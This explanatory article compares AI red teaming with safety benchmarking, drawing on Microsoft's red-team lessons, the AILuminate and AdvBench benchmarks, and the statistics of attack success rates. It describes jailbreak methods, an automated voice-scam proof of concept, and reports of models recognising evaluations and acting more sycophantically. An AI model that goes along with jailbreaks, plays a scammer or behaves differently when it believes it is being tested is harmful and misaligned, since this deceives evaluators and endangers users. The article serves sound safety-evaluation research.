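# The difference between AI red teaming and safety benchmarking

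## What did Microsoft's red team mean by "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking"?

AI red teaming and safety benchmarking are two ways to find out whether an AI product can cause harm, and developers often use both on the same product. In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's AI products before customers get them, published eight lessons from its work. The third is titled "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking".

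A safety benchmark is a set of test inputs with a scoring rule, which testers reuse to compare models on harms defined beforehand. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines benchmarks more broadly, as standardised tests for comparing AI systems "on a fixed set of tasks". *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons that covers 12 categories of harm, including violent crime, hate, privacy and self-harm. The tester sends a chatbot stored prompts from each category, one question and one answer at a time. A group of specially trained language models then checks whether each answer breaks the benchmark's written standard. The results determine which of five grades the chatbot gets, from Poor to Excellent, so that people can compare it with other chatbots.

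AI red teaming means probing an AI model or system for failures by acting as an attacker or an ordinary user, and adapting to what one finds. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product around it, including its filters, tools, data and users. According to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, the name comes from Cold War exercises in which the US Defense Department had a red team play the Soviets and a blue team play the Americans, and computer security people borrowed the idea a few decades later. In one of Microsoft's examples, testers laid text over an image to get an AI model to explain how to commit identity theft. The image didn't have to come from an existing test set, and if it had failed, the testers could have changed the wording or the picture and tried again.

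### The argument of Lesson 3

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents the eight lessons. All 26 authors worked at Microsoft, whose AI Red Team dates from 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, which, according to Microsoft, ranged from its Copilot assistants to open-source models and from text to video. The lessons are based on this work. None of the paper's five case studies tests the same product with both a benchmark and a red-team operation to see which finds more.

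Lesson 3 makes two arguments, and the simpler one is about timing. A new model may be able to do something earlier models could not, such as persuade people much more effectively, and that ability may make possible a harm that nobody has described yet. Writing a benchmark requires a description of the harm, because someone has to choose the inputs and decide what counts as a bad answer. So no benchmark exists when the harm first becomes possible. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that benchmark datasets measure "preexisting notions of harm". Someone first has to explore without a scoring rule, and the red team sees its job as working out what the new harm is and building the first probes for it.

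The premise looks sound. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and classified 170 of them as testing only for known, predefined risks. New harms also keep appearing. After a year of red teaming AI agents, Microsoft added seven categories to its list of the ways agents fail. Still, the argument shows only that benchmarks arrive late, and leaves open how good they are once they exist.

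The other argument is that risk depends on where a system is used. Language models sometimes make things up, which hardly matters in a tool for writing fiction but could injure someone in a tool that summarises patient records. This is the paper's Lesson 1, and Lesson 3 builds on it. Both tools may run on the same model, so the model's score cannot establish how risky either product is. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that no single set of benchmarks can fully assess the safety of an AI system.

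For support, Microsoft's red team cites an older critique of capability benchmarks rather than safety ones. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examines two famous examples, ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language exercises. Researchers had come to read a high score on ImageNet as progress in "visual understanding" and a high score on GLUE as progress in "language understanding". Raji and colleagues argue that neither dataset supports that interpretation, since each is a finite collection that particular people put together for practical reasons. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and dropped some over licences and awkward file formats. Of the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% came from the United States and about 1% from China. A high score shows that a model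 does well on one such collection, but it is poor evidence for the much bigger claim that the model "understands" images or language.

Bullwinkel and colleagues extend this argument from ability to safety. Harmless answers to a benchmark's prompts show only that the model answered those prompts harmlessly, and "this model is safe" is again a much bigger claim. The analogy is a good one, and the people who build safety benchmarks accept most of it. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, say that AILuminate's grades apply only to specific hazard categories and uses, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

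But Raji and colleagues, whose argument Lesson 3 draws on, still recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks in a known context. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, including adversarial testing. In the patient-records case, a hospital could write a benchmark for its own summarising tool, with its own kinds of records and its own rule for what counts as a dangerous error. Lesson 3 is a good reason to distrust one general benchmark for every product, but a much weaker reason to think that a benchmark cannot take context into account.

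### A scam with no benchmark to test it

The paper's example of a new harm is its second case study, on automated scams. The team wanted to know whether a leading language model could persuade people to do risky things, and whether a criminal could build a complete scamming system around it from parts that anyone can get. They wrote instructions that got the model to play the scammer and gave it some persuasion tactics. Then they connected it to one tool that turned a person's speech into text and another that read the model's replies aloud in a lifelike voice, so the system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim.

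Bullwinkel and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and report no success rate. The case shows that such a system can be built, but not how often it would work or on whom. The team arrived at scamming as a new harm to test by thinking about what a more persuasive model could be used for, rather than by coming across it while chatting with the model. They then built a system to try it.

A benchmark for persuading a target to hand over money existed before Microsoft's paper. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) dates OpenAI's MakeMePay test to 2023. In that test, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model, which is told that it has just received $100. The score is based on how often the target pays and how much. MakeMePay did not include voice, a human target or a real type of fraud, and there was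 probably no benchmark for running a spoken scam from start to finish. Whether the case study found a harm without a benchmark therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the harm.

Either way, the gap has since narrowed. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) released a benchmark for a common fraud on buy-and-sell sites, in which the seller offers a free item, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller in 120 written conversations, with a second copy of the same model as the buyer. The seller's instructions were plain and used no tricks to get around refusals. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). Because the buyers were simulated, the figure is weak evidence of how many people would fall for the fraud. But the benchmark provides a rate and a way to compare models for a kind of harm that Microsoft's team, less than two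 years earlier, could only show was possible.

### What the paper concedes to benchmarks

Bullwinkel and colleagues call the two methods distinct and also say that they complement each other. Benchmarks make it easy to compare several models on common data. Red teaming takes far more human effort, and what it buys with the effort is the chance of finding a new category of harm or a risk peculiar to one product. Its findings can then inform new benchmarks. (In May 2026 Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced a tool for turning them into repeatable tests.)

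Microsoft's advice to its customers makes the same concession more bluntly. *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* says that red teaming does not replace systematic measurement, and warns against treating the examples red teamers find as evidence of how common a harm is. A tester who spends a day looking for one bad answer and gets it has learned that the answer is possible, but not whether an ordinary user would see it once a week or never.

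Lesson 6, on harms such as bias and toxic language, describes how Microsoft divides the work. Partner teams run the benchmarks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues name two. *DecodingTrust* (2023) covers eight topics chosen in advance, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, and was originally made to improve software that detects hate speech. The red team's task is to go beyond such datasets. Ray describes a similar division of work. When the red team finds a problem, it passes it to a separate measurement team, which works out how serious it is.

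So "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" partly describes how Microsoft divides work between its teams. That doesn't make it wrong, but it explains why the distinction seems clearer inside the company than in the tests themselves. Lesson 6 mentions that the red team also assembles sets of prompts and scores the responses, which is most of what running a benchmark involves.

### Three contrasts in one lesson

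Lesson 3 groups together three separate differences between the methods: whether they look for new or known harms, test a system in its context or a model alone, and adapt their inputs or keep them fixed. In a textbook case, red teaming does the first of each pair and benchmarking does the second, but many real tests mix them.

Microsoft's summary of its lessons distinguishes the two mainly by what they test, with red teaming aimed at "end-to-end systems" and traditional benchmarking at individual models. But Ghosh and colleagues designed the AILuminate benchmark for whole chatbots, including their filters, and describe its grades as system-level results. The red-teaming exercise in the scam case study, meanwhile, began with a model, and the testers had to build the system around it themselves.

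Adaptive search and fixed inputs can also be combined. Hartvigsen and colleagues produced 14,174 of their statements with an adaptive attack, in which a program steered a language model, word by word, towards sentences that a hate-speech detector would misjudge. They then saved the results as a fixed dataset. Squire kept the instructions to buyer and seller fixed, but each message from the buyer answers what the seller has just written, so every conversation can be different. A benchmark can also store attacks. *DecodingTrust* used prompts designed to break a model's safeguards and found GPT-4 easier to mislead than the older GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests. But a fixed benchmark cannot create new attacks based on how the model being tested responds.

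Microsoft advises red teamers to begin with open-ended exploration, list the harms they find, and use the list to guide later rounds. From the second round on, then, much of their work is checking for known harms rather than looking for new ones.

The paper's fourth case study shows how much the three can differ. The team tested whether an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes. Testers wrote prompts that described people in everyday situations without specifying anyone's gender. One prompt described a secretary standing and talking to a seated boss. They sent each prompt to the generator 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. Microsoft describes the failure as showing only women as secretaries and only men as bosses.

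Gender stereotyping was already a known harm in 2024, and *DecodingTrust* had a section on stereotypes in text. The prompts did not change in response to the pictures. Each prompt was repeated to measure how often the stereotype appeared, since an image generator gives a different picture each time and a single male boss doesn't establish a pattern. Fifty pictures allow a rough estimate. If all 50 show a man, the true share of other results is probably below about 6%. The paper describes this as a red-team operation, but it used fixed prompts, tested for a known harm and counted the results.

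As in the scam test, the team designed the prompts to learn about one system and had no need to rank it against others. To turn the exercise into a small safety benchmark, they would need to do little more than save the prompts, write down the labelling rule and run a second generator on the same prompts.

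## What can a fixed safety benchmark show, and what does it miss?

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by what people knew about each risk beforehand, so their review is a good way to check Lesson 3's claim that benchmarks measure only known harms.

### Known and unknown risks

The sorting uses a grid from risk management called the Rumsfeld matrix, after the American defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns". A risk's place on the grid depends on whether safety testers are aware of it and whether anyone understands it well enough to have evidence of how it leads to failures.

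| Type of risk | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Testers watch for the risk and have evidence of how it happens | Toxic text, tested with established prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Testers expect the risk but do not know what form it will take | New ways around a model's refusals | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Researchers have documented the problem, but safety testers overlook it | Models doing worse on data unlike their training data | 5 |
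| Unknown unknowns | Nobody foresaw the risk | Harmful behaviour that appears when several models interact | 2 |

Lesson 3 describes current benchmarks well. Four in five of those that Yu and colleagues reviewed test for harms that people had already named and studied. The exact share is uncertain, and Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative. They searched for papers at the main machine-learning conferences and in a preprint library, and stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer showed new patterns. Their sample isn't random, and it excludes any tests that companies keep private. But they would have had to misjudge a great many benchmarks for the true share to fall below half.

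The counts are much weaker evidence that benchmarks have to focus on known harms. Known harms are the easiest to write tests for, so we would expect them to dominate even if other kinds of benchmark were possible. And 35 of the 210 do look for something new. For example, GPTFuzz and WildTeaming search automatically for new ways to trigger harms that people already understand.

It seems fair to defend Lesson 3 by saying that GPTFuzz and WildTeaming are red-teaming tools that happen to be in a review of benchmarks. The reviewers' search terms included "red teaming", and a program that keeps generating new attacks is not a fixed benchmark. This defence works less well for one of the two benchmarks in the last row of the table, in which Perez and colleagues had a language model write the test questions. Yu and colleagues credit that project with discovering unanticipated behaviour, including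 sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Testers can save such questions and put them to the next model unchanged. A stored set of questions can therefore reveal unanticipated behaviour if it is broad enough and somebody studies the answers with an open mind, but two cases in 210 are too few to count on this happening.

The review further supports Lesson 3's point about context. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 test a model with single, isolated exchanges, although people often use these systems in long conversations. Only 72 say explicitly which risks they leave out. Someone who sees a good score on one of the others has to work out for themselves which risks it doesn't cover.

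### What a pass rate leaves out

Yu and colleagues found that 166 safety benchmarks (79% of those they reviewed) rely wholly or mainly on the percentage of answers that pass or fail. Under this kind of scoring, a crude insult and a usable plan for an attack can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the cutoffs between levels.

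A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. On the AIR 2024 benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused similar shares of the prompts about violence and extremism (84.8%) and those asking for sexual content (80.6%). Yu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to estimate how common such requests are. Violence and extremism made up 0.79% and sexual content 5.93%.

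Multiplying the share of prompts that the model did not refuse by the frequency of the request gives a rough rate per query:

- violence and extremism: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0012, or about 1 query in 830
- sexual content: (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115, or about 1 query in 87

Two similar refusal rates turn into a nearly tenfold difference in how often the model goes along with a request. (The table in the body of the paper swaps the figures for these two categories. The appendix has them the right way round, and those are the ones used here.)

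The calculation is crude. WildChat's users may not be typical, and the formula holds only if a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts. The more frequent failure also isn't necessarily the worse one, since one answer that helps a violent extremist could do more harm than a great many explicit stories. Still, refusal rates alone seem insufficient for judging the risk.

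Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark to show that designers can do better. It tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, including teenagers who only hint at what is wrong or reveal it gradually over several messages. In the scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the benchmark's "Good" standard 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated total potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the reviewers estimate that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That figure depends on assumptions about how often teenagers have these conversations. But the benchmark does specify a group of users and a use, which general-purpose benchmarks lack, according to Lesson 3.

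### How much is a clean result worth?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that safety benchmarks still have value despite these criticisms, and shows how to calculate the evidential value of a clean result, a run with no harmful output. Kaur works at the research unit of APIsec, a security company, but the algebra is short enough for readers to check by hand. The statistical idea behind it dates from 1983.

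Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of the prompts in some category. The chance that it answers one prompt harmlessly is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it answers *n* prompts in a row harmlessly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true harm rate is only half as high, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

This ratio is the number by which a clean result should multiply the odds that the model has the higher rate rather than the lower one. A clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate if the ratio is near 0, and is no evidence for either rate if the ratio is 1.

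Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a well-known public set of harmful requests. The last column below assumes that the tester initially considers the two rates equally likely.

| Higher rate, *p* | Chance of a clean result at *p* | Chance at half of *p* | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
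| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.997 | 49.9% |

The same benchmark can provide strong evidence about a common harm and almost none about a rare one. With a harm rate of 1%, a tester would expect about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing none suggests that the true rate is probably lower. With a rate of 0.001%, the expected number is about 0.005. A model would almost certainly pass whether its true rate was 0.001% or half that, so the tester learns almost nothing from a pass.

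More prompts help, but the number required grows quickly as the harm gets rarer. To cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten, a tester needs 458 prompts when that rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 460,514 when it is 0.001%. Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone could feasibly run, though cheap machine-written prompts may raise that limit. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000, so the tester needs some other kind of evidence for them. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm, such as help with a biological weapon, is that rare, since nobody has good figures for the rates.

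If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the tester can also say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. (The same reasoning gave the 6% limit for Microsoft's 50 pictures.) A limit of 0.57% may be reassuring for mild rudeness, but if a product receives a million requests of the same kind, a rate just under that limit would still mean more than 5,000 harmful answers.

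If a model's rate of harmful answers is either 0.001% or half that, one harmful answer in 520 almost doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result hardly changes them. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce also settles whether the model can produce one at all, which no number of harmless answers can do. This is a good reason to have people look for failures when harms are rare. For common harms, Kaur says that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. That is true but easy to misread, because a single failure can also be evidence for the lower rate. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 favors 0.5%, since a model with the higher rate would usually fail more often.

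Comparing two models takes more data than checking one. In Kaur's simulations, a benchmark the size of AdvBench detected a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time, and a reliable comparison would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. This is a problem because easy comparison is one of the main advantages Microsoft's red team sees in benchmarks. Many benchmark users don't seem to check whether a difference could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks of all kinds, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

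### Where the calculation can go wrong

All these figures assume that the trials are roughly independent. But real benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, a correlation of only 0.1 within the groups means they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. As a rough guide, the likelihood ratio at a 1% harm rate then rises from 0.07 to about 0.46, which is weaker evidence.

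Benchmark results can easily be confusing. In Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, for example, four of 328 test prompts drew an answer that counted as harmful, which suggests a rate between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many answers were harmful. That number would be more useful because users receive answers, but Kaur points out that nobody can calculate it from what Anthropic published.

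The judge, the person or system that decides which outputs count as harmful, also has to stay the same, because *p* is the rate of answers that this judge would call harmful. If a stricter judge also counts borderline answers, *p* rises, and a benchmark may be able to measure a harm that was previously too rare to measure well.

The assumption that test prompts resemble real use seems the hardest to defend. A model that gives no harmful responses to one set of prompts could still cause any amount of harm on another, unless there is some reason to think it treats the two sets alike. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. However, the real queries came from ordinary users, while these benchmarks are meant to imitate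 people with bad intentions. It is unknown whether the benchmark prompts resemble real attacks because, as far as Kaur knows, no large public collection of real attacks exists.

The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests.

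Making a benchmark bigger doesn't help if the prompts were in the model's training data, or if the model has learned to refuse certain wordings without learning to avoid the harm. Another thousand prompts of the same kind will only make the tester more confident in a misleading score.

### When a failed attack is evidence of safety

Kaur's formula also works for red teaming, with the two harm rates replaced by an attack's chance of success against an unsafe model and its chance of success against an acceptably safe one. A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the attack is more likely to succeed against the unsafe model.

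Suppose a red team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It would then fail against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds, so a factor of nine is 3.17 bits. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 0.1%.

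Now suppose that the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, perhaps because the red team counts any rude reply as a success. A failed campaign is then equally likely in both cases, so it provides no evidence about whether the model is safe. A team that reports only how often its attacks work against unsafe models doesn't give readers enough information to tell these campaigns apart, because they also need the success rate against safe models.

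The percentages are invented to show how the formula behaves, and real ones would be hard to get. To estimate the first, a team has to run its attack on a model it already knows to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The second is even harder to estimate, because someone has to establish that a model is acceptably safe before attacking it. Each trial is also a whole attack rather than a single prompt, so an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has completed only one. For a second trial, someone has to start again from scratch, preferably a different person.

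The advantage of a skilled red team over a benchmark is that each of its trials may distinguish safe from unsafe models much better, but the team has to show that it does. This applies only to harms that have already been identified, because using the formula for either method requires someone to decide first what counts as a harmful result. Kaur's defence of benchmarks therefore does not answer Lesson 3's argument about new harms.

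Models may also recognise fixed tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-deployment test. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing did. A benchmark that reuses the same prompts probably makes its purpose easier to guess.

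## Can red-team results be counted and compared like benchmark scores?

Using Kaur's formula requires knowing how often an attack works, and red teams increasingly publish a number of that kind, the attack success rate. This is the share of attack goals that a red team achieved, according to a judge. Like a benchmark score, it is a percentage that depends on a set of inputs and a scoring rule, and people use it to rank models.

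### Red teaming as an automated scan

Microsoft itself offers a tool that produces this number for customers who want to test their own AI products. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced it three months after the company's red team published its eight lessons. According to its documentation (*AI Red Teaming Agent*), the tool comes with a set of harmful requests for each of several harm categories, such as violence and self-harm. It sends these requests to the product, either unchanged or altered with attack strategies from PyRIT, the red team's open-source toolkit. A language model judges the replies, and the customer gets a scorecard of attack success rates to help decide whether the product is ready for release. Apart from the attack strategies, the tool works much like the AILuminate benchmark.

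The documentation recommends the tool for evaluating "known risks at scale" and for choosing the safest model for a product. That November, Microsoft (2025) extended it to AI agents and advertised it as a way to catch regressions (failures that return after a change) and to "benchmark improvements over time". By the standard of Lesson 3, a lot of this is benchmarking. But when the target is an AI agent, the tool can write new prompts based on the software the agent controls and a list of forbidden actions that the customer approves. It can therefore take context into account, so a bank and a hospital would get different tests, but only for harms that somebody has already listed.

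Microsoft warns that the tool can produce false positives, and says that the best strategies use automation to find possible risks and experts to analyse them. Some of the scoring is crude. For example, the test for leaks of sensitive data checks for text in the right format, so even an invented bank account number counts as a leak.

A writer on Microsoft's community site ran an automated scan of one app with three models and got attack success rates of 0% for GPT-4o mini, 2% for Llama 3.1 and 12.5% for Hermes 3. But GPT-4o mini was running behind Microsoft's content filter, which blocked many of the attacks. The writer pointed this out, and expected GPT-4o mini to score 0% without the filter too. Still, the rates are a poor comparison of the models, though a fair one of the three app setups.

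### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

If one attack method succeeds on 65% of requests and another on 40%, people usually want to conclude that the first is better in general, which is a claim about attacks that nobody has run. Medical researchers face the same problem when they generalise from the patients in a trial to everyone with the disease. They would also learn little about which of two treatments was better by comparing three-year survival on the old one with two-year survival on the new one, however many patients they had.

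A red team has to say what quantity its success rate is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues want it to specify attackers' goals and how common each one is, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. Two success rates can then be compared only if the quantities they estimate are comparable ("conceptual coherence") and the rates are valid measurements of those quantities ("measurement validity"). Confidence intervals are not enough to establish either condition, because they only account for chance.

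Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate both conditions with studies of jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Most of the models tested are from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but the same mistakes are possible with any model.

In one study from 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an earlier one, both against a version of Meta's Llama 2. However, they generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and picked the one that looked most harmful. The earlier method got a single answer. Suppose that each answer has a 1% chance of counting as a success. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

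1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The same model would then have a success rate of 1% under one rule and 98% under the other. The 98% figure is more relevant to a determined attacker who can keep trying, and the 1% figure to somebody who asks once. But comparing a one-try rate for one method with a best-of-392 rate for another doesn't show which method is better. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the most extreme settings. The big gains came from collecting many varied answers and counting the attack as a success if any of them succeeded.

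The term "attack success rate" has more than one meaning. Jailbreak studies usually use it for the share of goals achieved, while Microsoft's documentation uses it for the share of attacks that succeed. If a red team makes ten attacks on each of ten goals, and exactly one attack on each goal works, the success rate is 100% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the number and arrangement of tries can reverse a ranking. On one model, an attack that had beaten another by 32 percentage points lost to it by 50 after the change. They used only 50 requests and did not test for statistical significance, but a swing of 82 points is too large to be due to chance.

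### Mistakes by the judge

Two red teams could agree on the number of tries and still get misleading results, because judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally unsafe systems, each giving harmful replies to half of all attacks. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Here are the figures for 100 replies from each system.

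| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful replies that the judge catches | 38 (76%) | 45 (90%) |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags by mistake | 8 (16%) | 15 (30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe, but the judge accounts for the whole difference. The problem is worse when harm is rare. If the true rate were 1% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the systems would score about 17% and 31%, and nearly all the reported successes would be mistakes.

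If a red team knows the judge's error rates for each system, it can correct for them. It subtracts the false positive rate from the reported success rate, then divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates:

- System A: (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50
- System B: (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

To find the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of replies from each system by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system, and say jailbreak studies rarely do this.

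Judges can disagree enough to change which model appears more vulnerable. In one older experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku an attack success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, giving them 64% and 36%.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) tested this more carefully by giving eight automated judges the same replies from two older Llama models. For one attack, the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The rate was higher for Llama 3 than for Llama 2 according to OpenAI's moderation tool (7.7% vs 3.5%), but lower according to a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark (1.9% vs 4.4%), although the classifier's gap could be due to chance. One researcher labelled the replies by hand and found little difference (5.0% vs 4.2%). The moderation tool had flagged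 34 Llama 3 replies that the researcher considered harmless, 32 of which appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. People can disagree, for example, about whether an attack has succeeded when a model responds to a request for fake news with a story too absurd for anyone to believe. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Many of the rest took a definition from an earlier source or left the judge to decide.

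The choice of judge matters less when the difference between attacks is very large. Wan and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack, and all eight judges scored it 58 to 91 points higher than the weaker one. But even a large difference can depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack at 96.0% with a program that only checks for stock refusal phrases, and at 2.7% with a language model that also checks whether the answer is specific and convincing. Of the 50 replies they read, 31 merely repeated the request, neither refusing nor helping.

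### Prompts that don't test the harm

Even a perfect judge is no use if the prompts don't test the right thing. In a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% at getting two OpenAI models to break the company's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with the policy OpenAI probably had at the time. They concluded that complying with one would clearly break the rules, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts ask whether the model can do something, such as generate campaign materials, without giving it enough detail to do it, so a model can answer yes without producing any materials.

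The same study also compared success rates across harm categories, but nobody had checked that the prompts in each category were equally difficult. A model could do worse on hate than on adult content only because the hate prompts were better attacks.

### Finding a failure without measuring it

Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for red teaming that aims to provide an "existence proof", which means showing that a failure can happen at all or discovering one that nobody expected. Red teams often have this aim, and it doesn't require a measurement. Microsoft's scam test had no success rate but still showed that somebody could build the system.

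The exemption is good support for Lesson 3 because exploring and measuring have conflicting requirements. A red teamer looking for new harms should feel free to drop a dull line of attack, switch to another feature of the product or change their mind about what counts as harmful, but any of these changes would ruin a measurement already under way.

A red team that wants to say that one product is safer than another, or that a fix has made a product safer, needs a definition of harm, suitable prompts and a judge that somebody has checked. A good benchmark needs the same things, and benchmarks don't get them right automatically. Chu and colleagues' political prompts were a fixed set that anyone could reuse, and Chouldechova and colleagues say that their arguments apply to other kinds of evaluation as well. They also write that automated approaches "blur the line between red teaming and safety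 benchmarking". When judging a number, it seems more useful to ask how the testers produced it than whether they call their work red teaming or benchmarking.

### What if the red team finds nothing?

A red team can provide an existence proof only when it finds a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. It adds that results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model has access to tools. Kaur argues that a failed attack can still be good evidence of safety if the attack is much more likely to work on an unsafe model than on a safe one.

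In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much instructions affect red-teaming results. They adapted the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises into 45 versions that varied in the type of harm and how precisely it was described. A language model followed each version to attack five models, including a copy of itself, with the same attack method and judge throughout. Across 20,812 usable attempts, the success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. It was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Changing the type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

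The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the rest. Only some of the five original sets of instructions had examples, and other differences between the sets could explain part of the gap. The attackers were also models rather than people. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate without its instructions is "uninterpretable". That seems a bit strong, since a 90% success rate would be worrying whatever the instructions were. But a low rate could easily be due to poor instructions rather than a safe model.

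Critics and defenders of red teaming agree on some points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that red teams sometimes fail to find vulnerabilities, but calls their methods "empirically effective" at finding them. Red teaming may therefore be a good way to find problems, even though a red team's failure to find any may be weak evidence that a system has none.

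Problems arise when companies or governments treat red teaming as proof of safety. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them. They looked at six early exercises and found no agreed standard for what to test or publish. Crowdworkers with little time tended to choose harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of harmful behaviour.

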